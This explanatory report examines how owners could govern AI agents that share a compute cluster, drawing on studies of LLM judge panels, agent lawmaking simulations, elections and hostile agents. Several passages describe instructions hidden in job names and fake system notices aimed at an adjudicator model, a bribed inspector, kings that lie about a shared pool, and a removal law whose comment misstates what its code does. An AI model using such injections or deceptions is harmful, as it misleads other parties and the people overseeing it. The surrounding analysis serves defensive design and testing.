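These three models are equivalent to 3/2.12, or 1.4, independent judges. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safe answers, the majority was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average model.

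Weaker models make different mistakes from stronger ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The enlarged panel did better than the three best models alone on the safety questions, but it was right in only 91.5% of the 400 cases, less often than those three. A designer therefore can't choose a panel by its diversity alone.

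*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, which is closer to deciding whether a crashed job falls under a clause about use. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Because the models tended to make the same errors, the nine together were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. They agreed unanimously in 319 of 1,000 cases and were wrong in 9.1% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. On a second set of sentences, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

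So a single good judge can be better than a panel, but the owners can't tell which judge is best without cases whose answers they know. They could write these cases themselves before the agents start, using invented logs and clauses whose meaning they agree on. Kohli's estimate of independence became stable after about 200 cases. The same cases can show which voting rule works best. When Hossain and colleagues used 100 known cases to choose among voting methods on each of eight other datasets, plain majority voting came out best on all eight.

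### Favouritism, planted text and the choice of judge

If A and the adjudicator both run on models from one company, the adjudicator might share A's misreadings or prefer arguments written in its own style. Kohli's results are relevant only to shared misreadings. The errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Choosing an adjudicator from a different company would therefore do little to remove shared mistakes.

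Favouritism needs a separate test. The owners could have B's model rewrite A's statements and A's model rewrite B's, without changing the facts or arguments, and submit the same disputes again. If A wins 110 of 200 cases with its own wording and 96 after the exchange, at least 14 rulings depended on who wrote the text. The owners should also swap the order of the parties, since all nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the answer labelled "A" in a comparison task, even though their instructions warned against such bias.

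An agent can also try to influence the adjudicator through the text it submits. In Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation contest, one agent got opponents to reveal their limits by disguising a message as a system instruction. A party to a dispute could hide an instruction to rule in its favour in a job name or an error message, and text that works on one model works on all its copies. The agents should therefore submit forms with record numbers and short answers, and the adjudicator should take the logs directly from the scheduler. The adjudicator should only be able to choose from a list of permitted rulings, so that a successful trick can't make it empty B's account. The owners can add hidden instructions to some of their test cases and count how many rulings change.

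*Agoran* (2025) proposes a marketplace for radio capacity in which a language model screens negotiation messages by comparing them with known patterns of abuse, collusion and excessive demands. Senders of borderline messages get a warning, while senders of malicious or fabricated ones get an automatic fine that temporarily reduces their influence. Because the screening model reads the suspicious messages, an agent may be able to manipulate it too. Senders that it misjudges also need a way to appeal.

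Whoever chooses the judge can decide the case. In some online markets for AI agents, the buyer's money stays in escrow, where neither side can touch it, until a third agent has inspected the work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in such markets, warns that the seller might bribe the inspector, secretly control it, rig the assignment so that a chosen inspector gets the case, or flood the pool with fake inspectors. If an attacker adds 30 inspectors to a pool of 20 honest ones and a panel of three is drawn at random, the attacker has a 60% chance of filling any given seat and about a 65% chance of holding a majority.

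The owners of A and B could each list acceptable adjudicators before any dispute arises. After a complaint comes in, a lottery could pick one from the names on both lists, so neither agent would know in advance whom to bribe. The adjudicator should get the same fee whoever wins.

### Enforcing a ruling

*The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an AI agent, and that an agent faces few consequences for breaking a contract other than being shut down. It proposes that the parties lock up their money in advance in a program on a shared ledger. If one agent hires another to run a computation, for example, the program checks a mathematical proof that the work is complete and then releases the payment. The program can decide and enforce the outcome only when code can check the contract's conditions.

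A ruling can take what the loser has locked up, but for anything more it depends on the loser's wish to stay. Suppose that A's deposit is 75 credits and the adjudicator orders it to pay 175. The service collects the 75 and threatens to expel A if it doesn't pay the other 100. If A could get 55 hours a day on another cluster, expulsion would cost it five hours a day. At its daily discount factor of 0.86, those lost hours are worth

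5 × 0.86 / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 31 credits.

A would rather leave than pay 100. The largest ruling the service can enforce is therefore about 106 credits, although the same threat would work far better against an agent with nowhere else to go. The owners can correct this imbalance by asking for larger deposits from agents that can easily leave.

A deposit doesn't help if the powerful party controls enforcement. If A's owner runs the scheduler, that owner can ignore an order to cut A's quota. An outside operator should run the scheduler, or it should accept only changes that both owners' systems have signed. If A's owner also owns the machines, B's owner may have no remedy except to sue A's owner, and people would then decide the dispute.

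An appeal that only adds more language models achieves little. In Kohli's experiment, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, and nine were equivalent to 2.18. An appeal is more useful if it brings new evidence or a different kind of judge, such as a panel of people.

The losing side can have a good objection to a rule even when the ruling applies it correctly. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) gives an invented example in which a compliance agent withholds a €340,000 payment. Three human reviewers find that the agent applied the written rule correctly, and the proposed system allows the rule to be revised in response to such a finding. An adjudicator allowed only to apply the rules would have to uphold the same decision in every such case.

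## Letting the agents write and change the rules

A rule can stop fitting the cluster when conditions change. The owners can prepare for some changes by agreeing on a formula instead of fixed numbers. Percentage shares adjust when a fault cuts the supply, and Nash's rule adjusts when B's workload shrinks. But a formula covers only the changes that somebody foresaw. If a third agent joins, the owners have to decide whose share shrinks. If B stops training models overnight and starts answering customers' requests, the time of day when B gets its hours starts to matter, and a daily quota doesn't set that time.

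*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) tested how well a good rule works when conditions change. Six agents running on the same model played a public goods game. Each agent had 10 tokens a round, and the program multiplied the pot by 1.5. An automated search had produced fixed rules that told agents to contribute all 10 tokens and pay to punish anyone who gave less. Other groups started without rules and voted on amendments every ten rounds. On a scale that combines productivity, survival and harm, the fixed rules scored 0.470 and the voting groups scored 0.380.

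The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so six agents who each put in 10 tokens each got back only 7.5. The fixed rules still made everyone contribute and scored 0.477, while the voting groups scored 0.536 and groups without rules scored 0.513. One more condition, such as "contribute only if the multiplier is above 1", would have prevented this, but no case in the search had required it.

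One weakness of the voting groups was that, in 30 runs across three games, none proposed that members pay to punish one another, although some proposed a 5% penalty for low contributions. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules found by a search and letting the agents amend them.

### Five decisions before the first vote

Owners who want their agents to make rules have to settle the procedure first.

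| Decision | Options | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a rule | Every agent, one agent per owner, or a separate drafting system | Whoever controls the proposals can keep a rule from coming to a vote |
| What a rule may alter | Timetables only, or also shares, fines and membership | A majority can expel a rival |
| How the system tests it | A trial run under today's conditions, or under several | A rule looks harmless until conditions change |
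| What voters see | A summary, the code or a list of effects | The presentation decides the vote |
| What majority it needs | More than half, a larger share or everyone | One owner dominates, or nothing ever changes |

The answers can differ from rule to rule. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for agents that run shared buildings, separates ordinary rules, such as tariffs and access rights, from a constitution that governs how the agents make and repeal them. The constitution is harder to change, and a system separate from the agents enforces it. On the cluster, the time limit on jobs could be an ordinary rule, while the shares, the membership and the voting procedure belong in the constitution. If agents could change the voting procedure by an ordinary vote, a majority could first loosen the procedure and then use it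 to remove any other protection.

### GovSim-SelfGovern

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm of Meta tested agents that write binding laws. His simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, adds lawmaking to GovSim's fishery and keeps its five agents, twelve rounds and doubling fish stock. Each agent now needs 7 tons of fish a round and can cover a shortfall from its savings. If its savings run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

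A law goes through four steps:

1. After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a common treasury and who belongs to the group.
2. A checker runs the law on a copy of the current state. It rejects laws that, for example, create resources from nothing or remove every agent. The author sees the error and can revise the law twice.
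3. The voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law changed in the trial run.
4. If a majority approves, the law runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

Rehm ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen series and Mistral five times each in every setting. All the agents in a run used the same model. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of the 40 runs in each setting that lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving. An agent that the others removed by law does not count as starving.

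| Fish supply | Final capacity | Sustainable catch | Five agents need | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

With ample fish, 30 runs succeeded with lawmaking, compared with 21 without it. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raised the figure to 21%, so the improvement is suggestive at best. Results also varied by model. With lawmaking, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

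With too few fish, only one run in 40 succeeded. Four agents need 28 tons, exactly what the lake can supply, so the group could have saved four members by removing one early. Extended reasoning raised the success rate to 27.5%. So did a treasury that started with 100 tons. (Letting one agent enact laws without a vote brought it only to 15.0%.)

Groups with extended reasoning and groups with a treasury succeeded equally often, but the treasury groups kept more of their members. All eleven successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five. Among the runs that reached round 12, an average of about two agents were still alive with extended reasoning, and more than four with a treasury.

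#### A reserve fund

After the lake shrank, it supplied 7 tons a round less than five agents needed. The treasury's 100 tons could cover that gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. But the agents had to pass a law to pay anything out, and five of the eight models never had a successful run with the treasury. Mistral Small 4 wrote a law that would have topped up poor agents without deducting the payments from the treasury. It passed the trial run because no agent was poor enough to trigger a payment, but the checker would have cancelled the payment whenever an agent later needed it.

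GPU-hours can't be stored, so a reserve for the cluster would have to hold credits that buy hours elsewhere. Suppose A and B need at least 80 hours a day between them and a fault cuts the supply to 60 for nine days, leaving them 180 hours short. If outside hours cost 2 credits each, they need 360 credits, which they could save in 60 days by each paying in 3 credits a day. The credits go unused until a fault occurs, and the agents may disagree about who can draw on them. The owners should agree on the payout rule in advance and test it with a simulated fault.

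### Why the agents rejected their own removal laws

The agents in GovSim-SelfGovern often drafted laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. In the runs without extended reasoning or a treasury, they proposed 2,171 laws and passed about a quarter. They passed 35.4% of the laws that limited catches and 23.4% of those that helped poor members. Laws that a trial run showed would remove a particular agent made up a sixth of all proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed.

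Agents that wrote a removal law almost never named whom to remove. They had the program select agents by a general criterion, such as time in the game, and learned from the trial run which ones it had selected. In the runs with too few fish and no extended reasoning, agents voted for their own removal law 66% of the time when it removed only others, and 19% of the time when it removed the agent that wrote it.

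Self-interest doesn't explain all of the opposition, because agents that a law would have spared supported it only 18% of the time. Suppose a law removes one agent, which votes against it. The law then needs three of the other four votes. If each of those agents independently votes yes with a probability of 18%, it passes with a probability of

4 × 0.18³ × 0.82 + 0.18⁴ ≈ 2%.

If a law removes two agents, all three of the others must vote for it, and the probability that it passes drops to 0.6%. Yet when fish were too few, agents proposed 118 laws that named victims, and 91 of these would have removed two or more agents at once. Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. A comment in its code described a fair lottery, but the program chose whom to remove by length of membership. The voters saw only the summary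 and the list of effects, so they could not compare the comment with the program.

Rehm had the models vote on a fixed removal law and added short notes to the ballot to test what influenced their votes. A note that removal required a proven violation and a prior warning lowered support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points. A note that the removed agent would not survive lowered it by only 10 points. When there were too few fish, 34% of voters accepted their own removal without a note, compared with 91% after a note about duty to the community and 2.5% after a note about self-interest. The note about duty also endorsed removal and promised a reward, so the 91% reflects more than an appeal to duty. Still, an owner may be able to decide how its agent votes by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions.

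### One law on several ballots

Agents were more likely to approve a removal law if it removed nobody during the trial run. Rehm tested this with a law that agents had passed in one of the runs. It limits catches when the stock is low and removes any agent that can't catch enough to survive. By changing only the stock level that triggers the law, he made the removal happen either at once or only if the stock later fell to 10 tons. Approval among voters was 8.3% when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 54.7% when the removal was deferred and the preview showed no effects.

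These two ballots differ in timing and name, so he ran another test that varied each separately. The table shows the percentage of voters who approved.

| | Removal now | Removal later, if stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot names the agent | 9.3% | 33.0% |
| Ballot doesn't name the agent | 15.0% | 55.0% |

Timing made the larger difference. But a law that may never remove anyone is milder than one that removes an agent today, so voters who accept only the deferred version aren't necessarily inconsistent. Of the 66 deferred removal laws that agents passed in the main experiment, 24 were in runs that later removed somebody, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim. The right-hand column is better evidence that presentation matters, because both of its ballots contained the same law with the same trigger. Adding one true sentence about whom the law would remove cut approval from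 55% to 33%. Most of that drop came from voters who learned that they were the agent at risk. Their approval fell from 54% to 15%.

Two thirds of the voters who judged the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it. In the original test, showing voters the full code instead of the summary lowered approval of both versions, to 35.4% for the deferred removal and 4.2% for the immediate one, but the gap remained.

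#### A ballot for the cluster

Suppose agent A proposes that if the cluster's supply falls below 70 hours, the scheduler suspends whichever agent used less the day before. A uses 60 hours a day and B uses 40, so in practice the rule would always suspend B. But today the supply is 100 hours, so a trial run shows no effect. A better ballot would show the results at 100, 69 and 40 hours, with B listed as suspended in the last two.

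The owners could build such ballots as follows:

- Fixed code runs every proposal through the same set of conditions, including a shortage, a new member and a change in workload.
- The ballot lists who gains and loses under each condition, in the same format for every proposal.
- The voters can read the code, and a separate program or model checks that the summary matches it.
- Arguments from agents appear apart from official information.

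The last point guards against forged notices. In a small test on one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm used an automated search for a persuasive message, which produced a fake official correction. It falsely claimed that fish were desperately scarce and that the victim had consented and would receive support. Approval of a removal law rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37.

If a proposed rule names the agents who would lose, they will vote no even if the rule would benefit the group. The owners can avoid this by having the agents vote on rules for a shortage while nobody can tell whom those rules will affect. For example, a rule could have the suspended agent chosen by lottery when the shortage comes, so that each owner knows its agent's risk. The owners shouldn't hide the names instead. Rehm's unnamed ballots did not create this uncertainty, because a careful reader could still work out from the listed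 catches which agent would be suspended.

### Leaders and votes without binding laws

Agents may also govern themselves by electing a leader. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested this on a similar fishery. Before each of six rounds, four candidates proposed plans. The candidate with the most votes led the discussion, but every agent still chose its own catch. Across three models, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and caught 55.4% more fish. Voters mostly chose candidates instructed to value the group's catch.

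The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of elections, because the groups without leaders contained none of these public-spirited candidates. With GPT-4o in groups of eight, the fishery lasted 5.8 rounds out of six under a permanent public-spirited leader, 4.5 under elected leaders, and only 1.1 under a permanent leader with competitive instructions. Elections therefore protect owners from a bad permanent leader when they can't tell in advance which agent would lead well. Catches were less equal with elections than under a good permanent leader, partly because some competitive candidates took large catches while altruistic ones took little.

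Agents may behave differently when the rules they vote on never take effect. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), models proposed rules for legal dilemmas, argued for them and voted, and the author of the winning rule earned points. Agents returned a vote to an earlier supporter 45% of the time in groups of five copies of one model, and 16% of the time in groups of ten different models. Part of the difference comes from group size, since random voting would give rates of 20% and 10%. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) also simulates elections, but as Rehm points out, the results don't take effect as executable rules. Such experiments can reveal favouritism and persuasion, but not whether agents will accept a rule that leaves them worse off.

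A system may also fail to carry out what the agents vote for. The company Emergence AI let groups of ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days and pass proposals with 70% of the votes of those present. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one town with several different models, the agents approved a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the agents published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. The owners of a cluster should therefore check the scheduler's settings after each vote.

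In the town of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, 98% of the 332 votes cast on 58 proposals were in favour. In the mixed town, approval was so low that it came close to gridlock. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town. They count approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, but high approval could also mean that agents settled their differences before they voted. An owner can test for rubber-stamping by submitting bad proposals, such as one that gives B's hours to A for nothing, and counting how many pass.

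A separate model can change the rules without a vote by the agents. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a language model reviews lawsuits at set intervals, especially those that no existing law covers, and adds, changes or repeals laws. On the cluster, such a model could draft a new clause after each dispute that the agreement didn't cover. But the rules wouldn't affect the model itself, so the owners might still want their agents to approve them.

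### An owner with three of five votes

Suppose five agents now share the cluster, each with 20 hours and one vote. A's owner runs three of them, and B and C belong to two other owners. A's owner can pass a rule by three votes to two that gives its agents 30 hours each and leaves B and C with 5 each.

| A rule needs | Can A's owner pass it alone? | Can B and C pass it without A's owner? |
|---|---|---|
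| Three of five agents | Yes | No |
| Four of five agents | No | No |
| Two of three owners | No | Yes |
| Three of five agents and two of three owners | No | No |
| All three owners | No | No |

Requiring four votes out of five forces A's owner to win over B or C, but it lets A's owner block every change. The requirement also fails if A's owner can add copies of A. With *k* agents against B and C, A's owner has *k*/(*k* + 2) of the votes. Five agents are enough to pass the 70% threshold used in Emergence World, and eight are enough to meet the four-in-five requirement.

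If votes are counted by owner, running extra copies of an agent brings no extra votes, although an owner may still register a second company to get one. Counting this way also lets two small users overrule the largest one. B and C could award themselves 40 hours each and leave 20 for the three agents of A's owner. Requiring a majority of both agents and owners prevents this but gives A's owner a veto. If all three owners must agree, each has a veto and can demand favours in return for its consent.

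Requiring a larger majority can also block a rule that the group urgently needs. In one of Rehm's runs with extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed a removal law by three votes to two, which would have failed if it had needed four votes. The group then reached the last round without starvation.

None of the first four voting rules stops A's owner from winning B's support at C's expense. The owner could offer B 30 hours instead of 20, take 65 for its own agents and leave C with 5. A guaranteed minimum of 10 hours per agent would protect C, but if a fault cut the supply to 40 hours, the cluster couldn't give all five agents that much. Guaranteeing each agent 10% of the day's supply avoids that problem.

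Separate owners may also form a bloc by accident if they rent the same model. In Rehm's first test of the ballots, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the deferred removal law on all 60 ballots and the immediate one, which named its victim, on none. Five such agents with five different owners would have voted unanimously each time, so their votes would have provided little more information than one vote. The owners can ask for different models, but they would give up some choice over their own agents, and different models can still make the same mistakes.

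The cluster's three owners could let any two of them change timetables and job limits, but require all three to agree on changes to shares, membership and the voting procedure. In an emergency, a majority of the agents and a majority of the owners could together pass a rule that expires after a day. The expiry would limit the damage from a hurried vote, but the agents would have to renew the rule every day until the fault was repaired.

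## Testing for unequal power, new members and hostile agents

The agreement between A and B can fail even if nobody changes its rules. One owner might buy the cluster, a third firm might join, or an agent might start acting on false information. The owners can prepare by running the agents on a copy of the cluster, changing one thing at a time and comparing each result with that of an unchanged run.

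### Unequal power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent in a shared commons more power than the others. In this simulation, called SovSim, four copies of one language model share a pool worth up to $120 for twelve rounds. An ordinary agent can take up to $30 a round. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool is gone for good. An agent that takes *z* from a pool with *R* left at the end of the round earns

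*z*/3 + *R*/4.

Taking $3 therefore earns an agent $1 but costs each of the four agents 75 cents. The agent that takes it makes a net gain of 25 cents, and the group loses $2 in total.

Borah compared a group of equals, who all choose at the same time, with three forms of unequal power:

- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
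- **King.** Three peasants choose first. The king can then take everything that is left.
- **King who reports.** The king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and they can't see the true figure.

The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
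| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total of 55** | **52** | **36** | **15** | **7** |

Some models did almost exactly the same thing in all five runs, so the 55 runs contain fewer than 55 independent observations. The agents couldn't talk to or punish one another. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved the same when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, so the titles don't seem to matter.

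The limit on the boss reduced the harm but did not prevent it. In the first six models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average under a boss and 4.5 under a king. Part of the remaining harm came from the workers, who behaved differently under a boss. GPT-4o-mini's agents never took more than a fair share among equals, but as workers under a boss they did so in 59% of their decisions.

A pool can also survive while one agent exploits the others. In the GPT-5 runs, the boss took about $30 every round while each worker took about $9. Together they took about $57, just below the $60 that a full pool can replace, so all five runs survived. An owner who runs this test should compare the agents' shares as well as check the total.

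In the last version, kings from the first six models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. They had been told that the figure didn't have to be true, so this is weak evidence about whether they would lie unprompted. Most of them understated the pool, which encouraged the peasants to take less. For these models, lying made no detectable difference to how long the pool lasted, but it increased the king's share.

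The peasants could have checked the announcement, since they knew the growth rule. In a separate test, all six models calculated the next pool almost perfectly, yet GPT-4o-mini judged the king's announcement correctly in only 6% of cases and Llama in 4%. Owners shouldn't rely on their agents to check such announcements. A few lines of code can do it, or the agents can read an independent meter.

#### The same powers in human hands

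SovSim copies an experiment from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), in which students played a single round. Groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals. Groups with a king earned significantly less, and their peasants took more than equals did, even though the peasants had to choose before the king.

Borah reports that GPT-4o's kings came closest to human kings, taking $17.40 in the first round while humans took $18.16. Borah appears to have misread the human figure. Cox and colleagues plotted each decision as 30 minus the amount taken, so $18.16 is how much a king took above $30, the most any other player could take. If so, human kings took about $48 of the roughly $70 that the peasants had left, and four of the six models that Borah compared took less than people did, while two took more.

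Even the corrected comparison is unfair to people, because they had no later rounds to consider. The models' last round is a closer match, and the GPT-4o king took about $75 in that round.

The human experiment also suggests a repair that SovSim didn't test. In a second version with equivalent payoffs, the players started with their own money and could pay into a common fund. Kings could raid the fund, but on average they took only 63 cents from it. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012) likewise reports that unequal power does more damage when people take from a pool than when they contribute to one. On the cluster, the owners could assign A and B their hours in advance and let them lend out what they don't need, instead of having both draw on an undivided pool of 100. This may not work with language models, because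 the human result may depend on people respecting what others have given more than what was common to begin with.

### An agent that can leave

The agreement restrains A because a breach would reduce it to 20 hours a day. Suppose A could instead move to another cluster and get *w* hours there. A gains 15 hours by cheating for a day, and on every later day it gets *w* hours instead of the agreed 60. It keeps the agreement if its daily discount factor is at least

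15 / (75 − *w*).

If A can get 20 hours elsewhere, the threshold is still 0.27. It rises to 0.75 if A can get 55 hours, and to 1 if A can get 60. At a discount factor of 0.86, A gains more by breaking the agreement once the alternative is worth more than about 57.5 hours.

B can't respond with a harsher punishment because A will have left, but a deposit still works. If A can get 60 hours elsewhere, it loses nothing by leaving, so the deposit must cover its whole gain from cheating, which is 75 credits if the monitor catches one breach in five.

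Owners have a reason to exaggerate their alternatives while bargaining and to understate them when someone sets the deposit. The price of rented GPU-hours is better evidence than either claim. The owners should repeat the calculation whenever that price falls, because cheaper rentals can weaken the agreement even if nothing changes on the cluster.

### An owner of the machines

Now suppose A's owner buys the whole cluster. A can then block B's jobs and use all 100 hours instead of 60. It gains 40 hours every day, so no discount factor makes the agreement worth keeping for A. This is the king's position in SovSim, except that using GPU-hours today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply, so A has no need to hold back for its own sake.

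B could pay at least 40 credits a day for its 40 hours, but that would make it A's tenant. To keep the agreement between equals, someone else has to control access to the machines.

Partial ownership causes a milder version of the problem. If A's owner supplies machines that provide 70 hours a day and B's owner supplies the other 30, A can withdraw its machines and get 70 hours alone. So a split that gives A 60 hours and B 40 won't last, even if it looks fair under a bargaining rule that ignores ownership.

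To test for such power, the owners can list every action each party's access allows, such as delaying another agent's jobs, editing the log or switching off a machine. They should then try each action on the copy and measure the result. If an action leaves A with more than 60 hours and B can't reverse it, A follows the rules only by choice. The owners can remove that access or change the split to reflect A's power.

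### New members

A new member adds demand even if it cooperates fully. If agent C joins the cluster and needs 30 hours, the three agents need 130 hours in total, and the existing shares have to shrink. The first test is therefore to run the agreed formula with the new demand and check whether any agent would get less than it could by leaving or fighting.

The next step is to run the newcomer with the existing agents. In the simulations described earlier, a single profit-seeking newcomer did a lot of damage in GovSim, and so did a single Qwen agent in a group of Gemini agents.

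Growth is also a risk, because large groups did poorly in two other games that Willis and colleagues tested, as well as in the commons game. In a public goods game, the program doubles the contributions and shares them equally. After many generations of copying, groups of four scored 65% on the same scale from worst to best, and groups of 64 scored 4%. In a collective risk game, where everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes, the scores were 57% and 23%. The owners should therefore test the cluster at the size they expect it to reach, filling the extra places with copies of the current agents and a few selfish ones.

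Newcomers may also have learned different conventions elsewhere. C might come from a cluster where crashed jobs don't count as use, and A could mistake C's extra hours for cheating. The bargaining agents that Stastny and colleagues trained separately clashed in a similar way. The owners can test for such differences by letting two groups of agents develop conventions separately and then swapping members between them. If both groups work well before the swap but waste hours after it, they need a written rule more than a penalty.

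### Replaced models

SovSim's results suggest that upgrading a model can cause failures that tests among equals would miss, although Borah didn't design it to test upgrades. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both kept the pool going in all five runs among equals and all five under a boss. With a king, GPT-4o still succeeded every time, while GPT-5's pools collapsed after 3.8 rounds on average. These were separate groups, each with four agents running on the same model, so the results don't show what happens when one member of a running group changes.

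The same instruction can also produce different behavior in different models. Zúñiga Bolívar asked models for aggressive strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Those from Qwen3-Max never cooperated, while those from GLM-5.1 cooperated 28% of the time even against other aggressive strategies. An owner who switches models but keeps the old instructions may get an agent that behaves differently.

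Even a change to a supporting program can affect the results. In that study, the models described their strategies in words, and a separate model, GPT-5.4 Mini, turned the descriptions into code. Cooperative strategies won most often in six of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and in nine when a different model wrote the code. Several of these results were close to ties, and the differences between models in how often aggression took over persisted. Still, A's owner should announce changes to the software around its model as well as to the model itself.

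The owners can test a replacement by giving the old and new versions the same recorded days and comparing how often each exceeds its quota. Small differences take many trials to detect. If the old version exceeds its quota on 2% of days and the new one on 6%, the owners need about 370 simulated days for each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They should also replace one agent at a time. If A and B both change in the same week and their jobs begin to collide, the owners may not be able to tell from the log which change caused the collisions. If they keep the old version available, they can quickly switch back to it.

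### Hostile agents

#### One defector

How far one agent's defection spreads depends on how the others respond to it. In the public goods game, the cooperative strategies that Gemini wrote for Willis and colleagues were closest to a strict rule of contributing only if all three other agents had contributed in the previous round. Those written by Claude and GPT were closer to a lenient rule of contributing if at least one other agent had.

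Suppose four strict agents are all contributing and one fails to contribute by mistake. In the next round, the other three stop. The agent that made the mistake contributes once more, sees that nobody else did, and stops too. None ever starts again. Four lenient agents would all keep contributing after the same mistake.

Lenient agents, however, are easy to exploit. If two of the four never contribute, the other two keep contributing. Each contributor then earns what it would earn if nobody contributed, and each free-rider earns twice as much.

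Groups that mix strict and lenient agents can fail in a way that is hard to foresee. If a group has one permanent defector, two strict agents and one lenient agent, the strict agents stop contributing first. The lenient agent then sees no contributions and stops too. If the other three agents were all lenient, cooperation would survive. Tests without a defector won't reveal this weakness, because all the agents will cooperate, so the owners should include a defector in every test. If a single day of overuse leads to a week of collisions, they can make the agents' responses milder or have the scheduler impose a fixed fine in place of retaliation by the agents.

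#### How many selfish agents a group can bear

Willis and colleagues also measured how results change as selfish strategies replace cooperative ones. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's groups did well until the share of cooperative strategies fell to around 40%, and then their results collapsed. Gemini's groups did reasonably well even when every agent had selfish instructions, because its selfish strategies cooperated fairly often. In the collective risk game, Claude's groups needed about 40% cooperative strategies to do well, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%.

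These thresholds are probably too optimistic for hostile agents. A selfish agent may still cooperate when it benefits, but an agent that wants the group to fail will accept losses to bring that about, so fewer hostile agents could be enough to cause failure.

#### A coordinated minority

A few agents can also change a group's conventions without cheating. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studied this in populations of language-model agents that had settled on a shared name for something. The researchers added a committed minority of agents that always used a different name. They counted the old convention as overturned when, after the minority arrived, both partners had chosen the same name in 95% of the last 3*N* interactions, where *N* is the number of agents. For most models, they defined the critical mass as the smallest minority that could do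 this within 30 rounds of the whole population.

The study measured this critical mass separately for each model. For Llama-3-70B, it also compared a weak convention with a strong one, a name the population tends to favor anyway. A single percentage can't serve as a safety limit for every group, because the critical mass may depend on the model and on which convention the minority attacks.

A simple calculation shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose each ordinary agent in a large population follows whichever rule most of its last five partners used. If a fraction *x* of all agents uses the new rule, the chance that at least three of five partners used it is

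10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵.

With a committed minority of 15%, this chance starts at about 3%. A few ordinary agents switch, which slightly raises the chance for the rest, but the process stops when about 20% of the population uses the new rule. With a minority of 20%, the agents who switch raise the chance enough for more to follow, and eventually almost everyone switches. In this example, the tipping point is between 16% and 17%.

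On a cluster with many agents, a minority could spread the habit of leaving crashed jobs out of usage reports. To find the tipping point, the owners can add agents that always omit crashed jobs to a test copy of the cluster, in steps of 5%, and note when the others start doing the same. To fix the problem, they can write important conventions into the scheduler, whose rules don't change with its users' behavior. They should also limit how many agents one owner may run, or an attacker can reach the tipping point by adding more.

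#### A misled agent

An attacker can come from outside the group. If shares are percentages, a forged notice that the day's supply has fallen from 100 hours to 60 would lead an honest B to take 24 hours instead of 40, leaving 16 for the sender. A forged notice that the supply has risen to 150 hours would lead A to take 90. If B still used 40, their jobs would collide, and each agent's log would appear to show the other cheating.

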